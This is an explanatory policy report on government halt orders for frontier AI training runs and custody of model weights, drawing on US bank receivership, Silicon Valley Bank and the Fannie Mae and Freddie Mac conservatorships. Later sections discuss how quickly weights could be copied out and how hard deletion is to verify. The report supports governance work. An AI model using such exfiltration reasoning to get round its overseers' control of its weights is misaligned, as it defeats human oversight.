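# Halting frontier AI training runs and taking government custody of model weights

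## What a halt order and government custody of model weights would involve

A halt order is a binding government order to stop a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Custody of model weights means that a government or its agent has physical and technical control over the files that hold the model. Together, these would be the most drastic step a government could take against a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. No US statute provides for such custody. Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems either, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law has dealt with halting dangerous machines. The closest existing parallel is the way US authorities take over failed banks.

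In a hypothetical case, a developer is some weeks into training a new model when its staff test a saved copy and find that it can break into the control software of power grids without human help. Officials see the results, conclude that nobody should finish training the model, and serve a halt order on the developer and the owner of the data centre. Engineers stop the run, and thousands of chips go idle. But the last save still exists, and anyone who holds the files can resume training from there. The officials therefore track down the copies, which include saves on the data centre's disks, backups in a commercial cloud, the copy that the testers used, and older versions that researchers kept for comparison. They either lock the developer's staff out of these files or move the files to machines that the government controls, and then have to decide what to do with them.

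### Training runs, weights and checkpoints

Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. A thief would want the finished weights because, as Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), anybody who has them and the necessary computers can run a private copy. The weights are also easy to carry. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model with about 380 billion weights whose final files take up 758 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a portable drive.

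The university's team published far more about its training runs than companies usually do, so its report gives a fair idea of what a halt order would stop. Training went in stages, each starting from the files that the previous stage had produced. In pre-training, which used most of the computing power, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of text. This took 450,000 steps, and at each step the chips processed about 33 million tokens and then slightly adjusted the weights. Mid-training did the same with a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. In post-training, the model attempted tasks such as searching the web or solving science problems, a checking program scored the results, and the training process adjusted the weights to favour whatever had worked. For a while the team had five versions of the model, each with its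 own speciality, which it then merged into one.

A halt order would have to say which of these stages it covers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, post-training and the use of models as three separate capacities that a government might need. An order aimed only at pre-training could miss most of the computation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for about 22 days, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, with some 10,500 chips. The reinforcement learning took roughly twice as much chip-time as the pre-training.

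A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, from which the run can resume. The *K2-Horizon* team saved one about every 250 steps, or around 1,800 over pre-training. It saved so many because large runs break down often. When chips fail or the model's error rate suddenly jumps, the team goes back to an earlier checkpoint and tries again. It rewound the largest model's pre-training run by more than one save interval on 40 occasions. The team deleted most older checkpoints to free up space, kept one from about every 5,000 steps, and had a scheduled job copy finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Its control software has a "terminate" command, which stops a run cleanly, and a "recover" command, which restarts it from the latest valid checkpoint.

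Engineers routinely stop training runs, and because checkpoints preserve the model, a mistaken halt would leave chips idle and delay the work by weeks but would not destroy the model. The same checkpoints would let a thief, or a developer who defies the order, resume the run. They would not need the complete checkpoint, since the team discarded the optimiser state (the running record that steers each adjustment to the weights) partway through pre-training and continued from the weights alone.

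### Why a few chips can run what thousands trained

Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it, takes far less hardware than training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that it usually takes tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model and a few dozen to run each copy.

The gap comes from the amount of work and the deadline. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and wanted to finish in weeks, so it spread the job over thousands of chips. Eight of the same chips, working at the same rate, would have taken about 46 years. Answering a user's question involves perhaps a few thousand tokens and changes no weights. For that, the machine mainly needs enough memory to hold the model's files, plus some room for the conversation. AMD (2026), the chip maker, calculated the memory needed for Kimi K3, a model with 2.78 trillion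 weights and files of about 1.56 terabytes. Split across eight of AMD's chips, the weights took up some 191 of the 288 gibibytes of memory on each, and the model ran and passed a test of basic correctness. AMD made no claims about speed. For a model with 550 billion weights, NVIDIA gives a similar minimum of four of its B200 chips or eight of the older H100s, and eight chips fit in a single server.

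One running copy of a model provides much less than a commercial service, which runs many at once. Developers also get better answers by letting models compute for longer on each request, which raises the computing power each copy needs, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. A thief with one server might therefore have only a slow, limited version of what the developer offers. But in *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that governments will find it much easier to restrain training than use, because a dangerous model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a handful to run. Officials can find a data centre with that many chips, but they are unlikely to find every server that could run a stolen file. Governments would therefore have to take custody before exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them.

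### Five acts that people confuse

Public debate tends to call halt orders and government custody of model weights "nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* objects that the word hides as much as it explains, and that the real questions concern custody, access, and who decides on release. This section separates five acts, using the example of a developer that sells an old model and is training a new one.

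| Act | What the government does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping training | Issues a halt order for the new model | Customers use the old model; the developer keeps the new model's checkpoints |
| Stopping use | Orders the developer to withdraw the old model | The new model's training run; the old model's weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Taking custody of files | Puts its own guards and access controls around the old model's weights | The developer owns the model and serves customers from the guarded machines; the new run continues |
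| Taking control of the company | Puts an official in the place of the board | Staff keep training one model and selling the other; shareholders keep their shares |
| Taking ownership | Acquires the company's shares, or title to a model | The same managers run the company, and no file moves |

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, but the weights stayed on the company's own servers. The US government also holds a stake in the chip maker Intel, but Intel's managers still run the company. Taking control of an AI company comes closest to achieving both a halt and custody of the weights, because an official in charge can tell staff to end a training run or hand over the weights, though appointing the official does neither by itself.

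Each act also addresses a different danger, so officials who choose the wrong one may leave the danger they care about unaddressed. Withdrawing a model from sale keeps customers from misusing it, but does not prevent misuse by the developer's staff or a leak to an adversary. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, raises both risks about unreleased models in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). A halt order stops the training run from making the new model more capable, but people inside the company can still use its latest checkpoint. Custody covers the model's files, but the developer keeps the staff, chips and know-how to train another model. Ownership gives the government legal title and a claim on profits, but does not itself restrict access to the model. It is also the clearest case of a taking, an acquisition of private property for which the US Constitution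 requires just compensation.

The US government takes control of financial firms in two ways. In a conservatorship, the company keeps operating under government control so that it can be preserved or restored to financial health. In a receivership, the government takes control of a failed company, and the receiver sells it or winds it up and pays its creditors from the proceeds. Neither was designed to handle dangerous files, and a developer whose model alarms officials may be financially healthy.

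### The top rung of a ladder

Regulators usually start with mild restrictions and impose harsher ones as the danger grows, with seizure as a last step. Under prompt corrective action in US bank law, for example, restrictions tighten as a bank's capital falls and end in seizure. For a frontier developer, the steps before seizure would be, from mildest to harshest, duties to report training runs and test results, outside testing and security rules, limits on who may use a model, and orders to withdraw a model or pause part of its training.

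The measures short of custody all leave the model weights with the developer and depend on it to obey. A government would take custody if it no longer trusted the developer to do so, or if it thought the harm from one leaked copy was too great to risk. The second reason may have more to do with the company's security than its honesty.

Published accounts differ on what such a ladder measures. The Cairo Review expects the US to move from visibility into the labs, to conditions on training and release, to building the labs into defence work, with seizure a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis comes. This is a forecast, and its third stage is hardly a penalty, because a developer with classified contracts and priority access to chips and electricity is closer to the state but may be less restrained than before. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) follows banking more closely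 by adapting Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. It proposes requirements that depend on a developer's capability and reach and that tighten when the whole field is advancing quickly. An index of the pace of progress would trigger the tightening, with results from dangerous-capability tests as a faster signal. The banking version is more useful for deciding when to seize something, because it ties the severity of the measure to something officials can observe. However, rapid progress across the industry is a reason to ask more of every developer, and it gives officials little basis for deciding whether to take custody of a particular model.

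Someone must also have the authority to take each step on this ladder. Perez argues that the popular image of a kill switch is misleading because a switch is only a device. Lawmakers still have to decide who may stop what, which evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. US lawmakers have not settled these questions for any step on the ladder.

### Secure, run or destroy

A government with custody of the weights has three choices. One is to secure them, which means keeping the files under guard and letting nobody run them. This would nearly always come first, because it keeps the other choices open and gives the government time to find out how dangerous the model is. But as long as the files exist, spies may try to steal them, and the officials who control access may be tempted to use them.

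A government that holds the weights can run the model or have someone else run it on its behalf. It might do this to study the danger, to maintain a service for hospitals and businesses that rely on it, or to serve the state's own ends, such as finding flaws in an adversary's networks. Though very different, all three uses would require giving people working access to the weights or to the machines that hold them, and each person with access adds another way for a copy to get out.

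The government could instead destroy the weights. It would be hard to show that no copy survives, because ordinary training will already have spread the model over many chips and checkpoints. Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A government could also combine these options, for instance by keeping one guarded copy for study and deleting all the others it can find.

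## How failing banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were taken over

Congress gave federal officials the power to close national banks in the 1860s, but for about a century it gave them few milder powers. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, by the legal scholar Tarullo, describes the problems this caused. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, could put a bank into receivership for any breach of the banking statute. But closing a bank over a modest breach would cut off credit to businesses that relied on it, so comptrollers sometimes let breaches pass. When a bank lent recklessly without breaking the statute, the Comptroller could complain but had no legal remedy. In 1966 Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials behind them, and in 1978 it added fines.

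Regulators now had milder tools, but nothing forced them to use the harshest one in time. In the banking crisis of the 1980s they often let troubled banks stay open, a practice known as forbearance, and many of those banks lost still more money before they closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). In 1991 Congress introduced prompt corrective action to make regulators step in sooner. It also required the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, to deal with each failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least.

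### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owns and paid everything it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can make some bad loans without endangering its depositors. Section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code divides banks into five categories by capital and sets consequences for each.

| Category | Capital | Main consequences |
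|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Significantly above the required minimum on every measure | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | At or above the minimum on every measure | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below the minimum on any measure | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
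| Significantly undercapitalised | Significantly below the minimum on any measure | The regulator must take at least one further step, such as ordering a share sale or a merger, capping deposit rates or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Below a critical level, which for tangible equity is at least 2% of total assets | The regulator generally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator |

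Regulators set most of the thresholds. The leverage ratio compares a bank's core capital with its total assets, and a bank needs at least 4% to be adequately capitalised and 5% to be well capitalised. The final category uses tangible equity, which is stricter because it leaves out assets such as goodwill that a receiver could not sell. The statute lets regulators set this threshold between 2% of total assets and 65% of the minimum leverage requirement, which at a 4% minimum comes to 2.6%. They chose 2%. A bank with $10 billion of assets therefore reaches the threshold when its tangible equity falls to $200 million, while its books still show more assets than debts. Acting this early makes sense because, by the time a bank's books show no equity left, its assets may well sell for less than it owes.

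Within 90 days of a bank crossing the line, its regulator must appoint a receiver, or a conservator if the FDIC agrees. The regulator can take other action instead if the FDIC agrees, but it must document why that would better protect the insurance fund. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again.

The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still below the line on average over the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first crossed. The only exception is if the regulator finds, with the FDIC's agreement, that the bank has positive net worth, has largely kept to an approved plan, is profitable or on a lasting upward trend, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable and that they do not expect it to fail. Officials can therefore delay a seizure for about a year, but they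 must keep giving written reasons.

Meanwhile the bank cannot make large deals outside its usual business without the FDIC's written approval. After 60 days it must generally stop payments on subordinated debt, which ranks behind its debts to ordinary creditors.

If regulators find a bank in an unsafe condition, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard, they can treat it more harshly than its capital alone would justify. For example, they can subject an undercapitalised bank to the measures meant for a significantly undercapitalised one. But they cannot use this power to start the 90-day clock, which depends on capital alone. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must report on why the bank failed and how the regulator supervised it. Researchers still dispute how well these rules worked in later crises.

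### Closing a bank

FDIC staff usually start weeks before the closing, going through the bank's books and privately inviting healthy banks to bid for it. On the day of the closing, most often a Friday, the authority that chartered the bank revokes its charter and appoints the FDIC as receiver. That authority is the Comptroller of the Currency for a national bank and the state regulator for a state bank.

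The FDIC then acquires by law all the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers, so it does not have to buy the assets or ask the board to cooperate. It can collect loans, sell buildings and drop contracts it finds burdensome. A failed bank goes through the FDIC's own administrative procedure rather than bankruptcy court.

In practice, insured depositors come first. In the usual deal, another bank takes over the deposits and buys some or all of the loans, and the branches open on Monday under new ownership. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can move the deposits to a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that it controls. A bridge bank can last for two years, or up to five with extensions. The FDIC can also pay insured depositors their account balances directly.

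The receiver then sells whatever remains, which can take years, and pays claims in a fixed order. Its own expenses come first, followed by deposits, other general creditors, subordinated debt and finally shareholders. Each group must be paid in full before the next receives anything.

Suppose a bank fails with $9 billion of deposits, $7 billion of them insured, and its assets sell for $8 billion. The receiver keeps $100 million for its expenses, which leaves $7.9 billion for depositors, or about 88 cents on the dollar. The FDIC has already paid the insured depositors in full, so it takes over their claims. It gets back about $6.1 billion, and the insurance fund loses the other $0.9 billion. The uninsured depositors lose about $240 million of their $2 billion. Other creditors and the shareholders receive nothing.

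### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and well over 90% of its deposits by value were above the insurance limit. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced it had sold $21 billion of securities at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected requests for about $100 billion more the next day.

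California's banking regulator closed the bank on the morning of Friday 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC had no buyer ready. It created a new institution to hold the insured deposits and told customers with larger balances that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. Many of those customers were companies that needed the money to pay wages.

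Over the weekend officials worried that uninsured depositors at other banks would run too. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday 12 March. The same day, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen invoked the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC depart from the cheapest option when that option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Invoking it requires a recommendation from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's, and the Treasury Secretary must consult the President. The exception allowed the FDIC to protect every depositor at both banks.

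On Monday 13 March the FDIC moved all of SVB's deposits and nearly all its assets into a bridge bank. It appointed Tim Mayopoulos, who had run Fannie Mae during its conservatorship, as chief executive. On 26 March First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to take over the deposits and buy $72 billion of loans at a $16.5 billion discount. About $90 billion of securities and other assets stayed with the receiver.

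The cost to the insurance fund is still an estimate, because it changes as the receiver sells assets and settles claims. The FDIC first put the cost of SVB's failure at about $20 billion. By March 2024 it estimated a loss of $22.5 billion for SVB and Signature together, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. The FDIC has since lowered the $19.2 billion estimate, and the Congressional Research Service gave it as $16.7 billion in July 2026. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of the exception from other banks through a special charge, which fell on 110 banking groups with more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits. The failed banks' shareholders and bondholders were not protected.

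The Congressional Research Service leaves open whether the exception was necessary. It may have stopped a wider run, but the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk on its own, and other banks might have coped without help. The rescue also gave large depositors less reason to care how safely their banks operate. Officials had a weekend to decide whether to accept a known cost to prevent a panic that might never have happened.

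Prompt corrective action played no part in SVB's seizure. The bank counted as well capitalised until it failed, and Tarullo notes that the large banks that failed that spring seem to have mostly complied with the rules beforehand. California's regulator instead used its ordinary power to close a bank that could not pay its depositors, which let it seize SVB within two days of the bank's announcement.

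### The 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors will be paid even if the borrowers default. Congress chartered both firms, but private shareholders owned them. By 2008 the firms owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, close to half the US total, and house prices were falling. Investors had long assumed that the government would back the firms, although the law did not require it to.

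President Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA) on 30 July 2008. It created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let the agency's director appoint the FHFA as conservator or receiver of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The firms' previous regulator could appoint a conservator but could not put them into receivership. HERA also gave Treasury temporary authority to buy the firms' shares and debt.

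The FHFA got a system of capital categories much like the one for banks, but with more room for judgement. Under the U.S. Code provisions on mortgage firms, its director can sometimes reclassify a firm from significantly to critically undercapitalised. The director can also appoint a conservator whatever the firm's capital category, on grounds such as an unsafe condition or the consent of the firm's board.

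Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both met their formal capital minimums when the government took them over. On 30 June 2008 Fannie Mae reported about $47 billion of core capital against a statutory minimum of about $33 billion, and Freddie Mac reported about $37 billion against $29 billion. The FHFA thought these figures overstated the firms' strength, given the losses still to come and how hard it had become to raise new capital. It formally classified both as undercapitalised for that quarter, but only in October, a month after the takeover. The two firms' losses in 2008, which together exceeded $100 billion, supported its view. Officials therefore acted on a forecast while both firms still passed the official test, which is probably the most relevant fact here for anyone designing a rule for AI developers.

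Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and FHFA director James Lockhart met the firms' leaders on Friday 5 September. Both boards consented to conservatorship on Saturday, which Fannie Mae treats as its start date, and officials announced it on Sunday. The boards had little choice, because the officials had made clear they would go ahead regardless. Their consent was still legally useful, because it is a sufficient ground for appointing a conservator, and HERA protects directors from liability to shareholders for giving it. A firm has 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator, but neither firm did.

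The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took over the powers of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders, directors and officers, and replaced both chief executives. The firms were still buying and guaranteeing mortgages the following Monday. Shareholders kept their shares, which continued to trade, but lost their votes and dividends.

### Treasury's terms

Treasury promised each firm up to $100 billion, which the firm could draw whenever its debts exceeded its assets. In return, each firm gave Treasury one million senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares, with an initial total claim of $1 billion. Every dollar a firm drew added a dollar to this claim, and the firm owed a 10% annual dividend on the total. Each firm also gave Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in this case 79.9% of the firm's common stock for a nominal amount. A stake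 of 80% or more might have forced the government to put the firms' debts on its own books.

As losses grew, Treasury raised its commitment to $200 billion per firm in 2009, and later that year agreed to cover whatever the firms needed through 2012. Together, the two firms drew about $191 billion.

By mid-2012 Treasury's claim was about $189 billion, so the firms owed nearly $19 billion a year in dividends, and paying them did not reduce the claim. When the firms could not earn that much, they drew money from Treasury to pay the dividend, and each draw increased the claim and therefore the next dividend.

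On 17 August 2012 the FHFA and Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with what became known as the net worth sweep. Each quarter, each firm would pay Treasury all of its net worth above a small reserve, or nothing if it had no surplus. This ended the circular borrowing, but it also prevented the firms from rebuilding their capital and ordinary shareholders from ever receiving a dividend.

The timing made the change far more valuable to Treasury than it may have looked. In 2013 the firms paid $130 billion under the sweep, compared with the $19 billion they would have owed under the old dividend, according to the appeals court opinion in FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*. Part of the 2013 payment came from a one-off gain, because the firms had become profitable enough to put old tax credits back on their books. By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more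 than they would have owed under the fixed rate. They no longer pay the dividend in cash, but their profits still add to Treasury's claim.

Officials could defend the sweep as a way to stop the firms from paying dividends out of Treasury's commitment until it ran out. The shareholders answered with evidence that, two weeks before the announcement, Treasury and the FHFA had received a report showing that the firms' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend. By their account, the government changed the terms just as the firms were recovering.

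### What the shareholders won

The shareholders could hardly challenge the takeover itself, but they spent more than a decade fighting the sweep. HERA bars courts from taking any action to "restrain or affect" the FHFA's work as conservator. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this clause blocked the shareholders' claim that the sweep violated the statute, because the FHFA had acted within its powers. A conservator normally acts for the good of the company, but HERA also lets the FHFA act in its own interests, which the Court read to include the public's. The firms had repeatedly borrowed to pay their dividends, so the Court concluded that the FHFA could reasonably have thought the sweep served the public.

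The Court also held that Congress could not protect the FHFA's director from dismissal by the President. This made the conservator more directly answerable to the White House, and President Biden replaced the director that day.

The shareholders' one surviving claim was that the sweep broke an implied promise in their contracts with the firms that nobody would use discretion under those contracts arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive them of what they had bargained for. They measured the harm by the fall in the firms' share prices on the day the sweep was announced, about $1.6 billion in all. The first trial, in 2022, ended in a hung jury. On 14 August 2023 a second jury found for the shareholders and awarded $612.4 million. The judge later added interest, which brought the total to $812 million.

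The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the judgment on 24 July 2026. It said *Collins* concerned an attempt to undo the sweep, while these shareholders wanted damages, which would not restrain the FHFA. The FHFA argued that its broad discretion under HERA left no room for an implied promise. The court replied that wide discretion gives more reason to require good faith in using it. It also pointed to undisputed evidence that the sweep was unprecedented, so investors could not have expected it. The court added that people who buy new shares in future could not make the same argument about another sweep, because they would know that the FHFA might impose one.

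The court refused a much larger remedy, the $48 billion in restitution that some shareholders had requested. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the award would have interfered with the FHFA's authority as conservator. Shareholders have also failed so far to win compensation for a taking. In August 2025, another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one such suit over the sweep, as Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reports.

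The $812 million judgment equals about half of one percent of the extra money Treasury had received by the end of 2022. The comparison gives a rough sense of the risk officials ran, but it does not measure what the shareholders lost, since they had no right to all of the firms' profits. The courts left the conservatorship and the sweep in place and awarded limited damages 14 years after the FHFA and Treasury changed the terms.

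### Eighteen years of conservatorship

In 2008 the FHFA described conservatorship as a way to return Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to normal business, and officials commonly called it temporary, but both firms were still in it in late 2026. By then Fannie Mae was out of immediate danger. It had a net worth of $116.5 billion at the end of June, after 34 profitable quarters in a row, according to Fannie Mae's *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026), and Fannie Mae (2026) reported another $4.2 billion of profit for the third quarter.

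The Trump administration had discussed selling shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to the public, but the plan stalled. In June 2026, analysts expected further delay after Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, also became the country's intelligence chief (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined the administration would deal with the firms' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By November, the trade press was describing the effort as a failure (Pascus, 2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*).

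The government still uses its control. In August 2026 it dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). An official said some of the jobs were eliminated because AI had become more capable.

The government is under little pressure to end the conservatorships because the firms are profitable and mortgage lending continues. Releasing them would mean deciding what happens to Treasury's claim, how much capital the firms need and whether the government still guarantees their debts. HERA sets no deadline for the FHFA to settle these questions. Bank law, by contrast, limits how long a bridge bank can exist, and the FDIC must eventually sell it or wind it up.

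### Why officials could act within days

Both takeovers relied on a statute written for the purpose. The FDIC's powers as receiver had existed for decades. The crisis prompted Congress to pass HERA only 38 days before the FHFA used it, but Congress had debated versions of the reform since at least 2005 and borrowed many of the conservator's powers from bank law. HERA is therefore weak evidence that Congress can create such a regime from scratch in the middle of a crisis.

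The agencies also had experienced staff. The FDIC closed 25 banks in 2008 and 140 in 2009, so it had a practised routine for closings, with standard contracts and a list of likely bidders. The FHFA was new, but it inherited the old regulator's examiners, who had supervised both firms for years. Neither agency depends on Congress for an annual budget, because banks pay into the FDIC's fund and the mortgage firms pay levies to the FHFA. A federal appeals panel held that the FHFA's funding was constitutional (Orrick, 2026).

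Money for the rescues was also ready. The FDIC's insurance fund held about $128 billion at the end of 2022, and the Treasury backed it. In 2008 HERA had already authorised the Treasury to invest in the mortgage firms, so Paulson did not need another vote to promise them $200 billion. Without that promise, a takeover might have frightened the firms' lenders more than it reassured them. In both cases the money also gave people outside the company a reason to stay calm. SVB's customers stopped pulling out their money because the FDIC had promised to protect all of it.

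A lawsuit could not hold up the takeover for long because the law limited court orders. A clause in bank law, similar to HERA's, stops courts from restraining the FDIC as receiver. Owners and creditors can still sue for money, as the mortgage firms' shareholders did, and they sometimes lose. In August 2026 a federal judge rejected a $1.71 billion claim against the FDIC over SVB's collapse, according to a Reuters headline carried by Modern Action's *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (2026). The arrangement works because money can make up for most of what a creditor or shareholder loses, even years later.

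Finally, most of the staff stayed. An official who takes legal control of a mortgage firm still needs several thousand employees to keep coming to work, and no statute can make them. The FDIC offered SVB's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac planned about $210 million in retention bonuses for some 7,600 employees, and went ahead despite public anger about bonuses at rescued companies. It also helped that the job market was terrible in 2008 and that employees did much the same work for the conservator as they had the week before.

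## How model weights differ from a failed bank's balance sheet

The FDIC can close a bank over a weekend because its staff know what a bank owns, whom it owes and who is likely to buy it. Officials who took over an AI developer would find that its assets, creditors and likely buyers were all different from a bank's. The table compares the failed bank from the earlier example with a hypothetical developer whose newest model can break into power grid control software. All figures are illustrative.

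| | Failed bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it owns | Loans and bonds that would sell for $8 billion | $20 billion of cash, $5 billion of chips and equipment, and model weights with no agreed price |
| What it owes | $9 billion of deposits | $5 billion of loans and bills, plus $80 billion promised for future computing power |
| Whom it owes | Households and businesses with accounts | Lenders, cloud companies and customers who have paid in advance |
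| Public insurance | Covers $7 billion of the deposits | None |
| Value of the owners' shares | Nothing | $400 billion |
| Who could buy it | A healthy bank | A rival developer or a large cloud company |
| Where the danger lies | In debts it cannot pay | In the weights |

A failed bank hurts people because it owes them money it does not have, so a receiver who paid every depositor in full would solve most of the public problem. The loans on the bank's books endanger nobody. The developer's debts are ordinary, but it owns a dangerous model, and paying all its creditors would not make that model any safer.

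Deposit insurance works because money fully replaces a lost deposit. Money would do much less for people harmed by an attack on a power grid, and the developer might be unable to pay them anyway. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. A proposal in Lawfare lists this among the reasons that frontier developers spend too little on safety, and would have them share any liability that one of them cannot pay. That would make them a little more like banks, whose fees pay for the FDIC's insurance fund.

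### A dangerous developer may be solvent

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, at an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year. If its next model alarmed officials, they would be dealing with one of the world's most valuable companies.

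Officials can take over a financial firm that still meets its capital minimums. They did this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they expected losses to use up the remaining capital. They would have no such forecast for a profitable AI developer. Its shareholders would have far more to lose than a failing bank's, and they could blame the government's decision for most of the loss, so they would have strong reason to challenge it in court.

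Seizing a healthy developer could also make it fail. Anthropic's contracts for computing power total $630 billion by Tully's count, and it must pay about $441 billion of that whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's cash at $131 billion. By either estimate, Anthropic has committed to spend several times the cash it has and needs future sales to cover the difference.

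Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If an order to stop selling models eliminated all revenue, $122 billion would cover spending at that rate for about three years, or for a little over a year if spending kept growing fourfold annually. Officials could therefore start with a conservatorship for a solvent company and end up with a receivership for a bankrupt one.

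### One loan, many copies

A loan has one holder at a time. When the FDIC sells a mortgage, the borrower starts paying the buyer. A photocopy of the loan agreement is worthless, because courts enforce the debt only for its lawful owner. But a copy of a model's weights runs as well as the original, and whoever has it can use it without legal title.

Copying is also fast. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, total around 1 terabyte, according to Barnett. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the transfer time over a connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second is

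$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds} \approx 13\ \text{minutes}.$$

According to an older FDIC handbook, resolving a failed bank generally takes 90 to 100 days, not counting the settlement of accounts afterwards. The FDIC sold SVB in a hurry, but reaching a deal with First Citizens still took 16 days from the bank's closing. Even the weekend between a Friday closing and a Monday reopening lasts about 60 hours, long enough to send the file in this example 270 times in a row.

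A 13-minute transfer requires access to the weights and an open line at full speed. If the developer had capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of that rate, the same transfer would take more than nine days. The time officials have therefore depends largely on security measures the developer took before they arrived.

A thief needs to copy model weights only once, and the developer may not notice because the original stays in place. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was obvious within hours and ended with a government guarantee, but officials have no equivalent way to retrieve a copied file.

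An undercapitalised bank generally gets 45 days to submit a recovery plan, and if it wastes that time, the insurance fund loses money. Giving a developer the same notice would give any employee who opposed the seizure 45 days to hide a copy of the weights. Officials would therefore have to secure the weights before hearing the developer's objections.

Authorities would also have to trace any copies the developer had given to partners. If only a limited group had received copies, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

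### Why a quick sale could spread the danger

When a bank fails, the FDIC's main task is to market it to potential buyers, according to *Crisis and Response*, the agency's history of 2008 to 2013. A sale to a healthy bank works because the buyer has enough capital to absorb losses that the failed bank could not.

A healthy rival would be the natural buyer for a developer too, since it has the chips and engineers to use the model. But its strong finances would not make the model safer. The buyer could resume training from the last checkpoint, use the model to improve its own, or sell access to it. The buyer's engineers and backup systems would hold new copies, and the original developer's staff would still know how they built the model.

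The auction would add its own risks. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill wants failed banks sold more competitively and has called the rules on who may bid "too restrictive when it comes to large failures", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). More bidders usually mean a better price and a smaller loss for the insurance fund, but bidders want to examine what they are buying. A bank can show them its loan files without handing over the loans, whereas anyone who receives a model's files has the model. The seller could instead let bidders test the model on guarded machines, but even that would show them what it can do.

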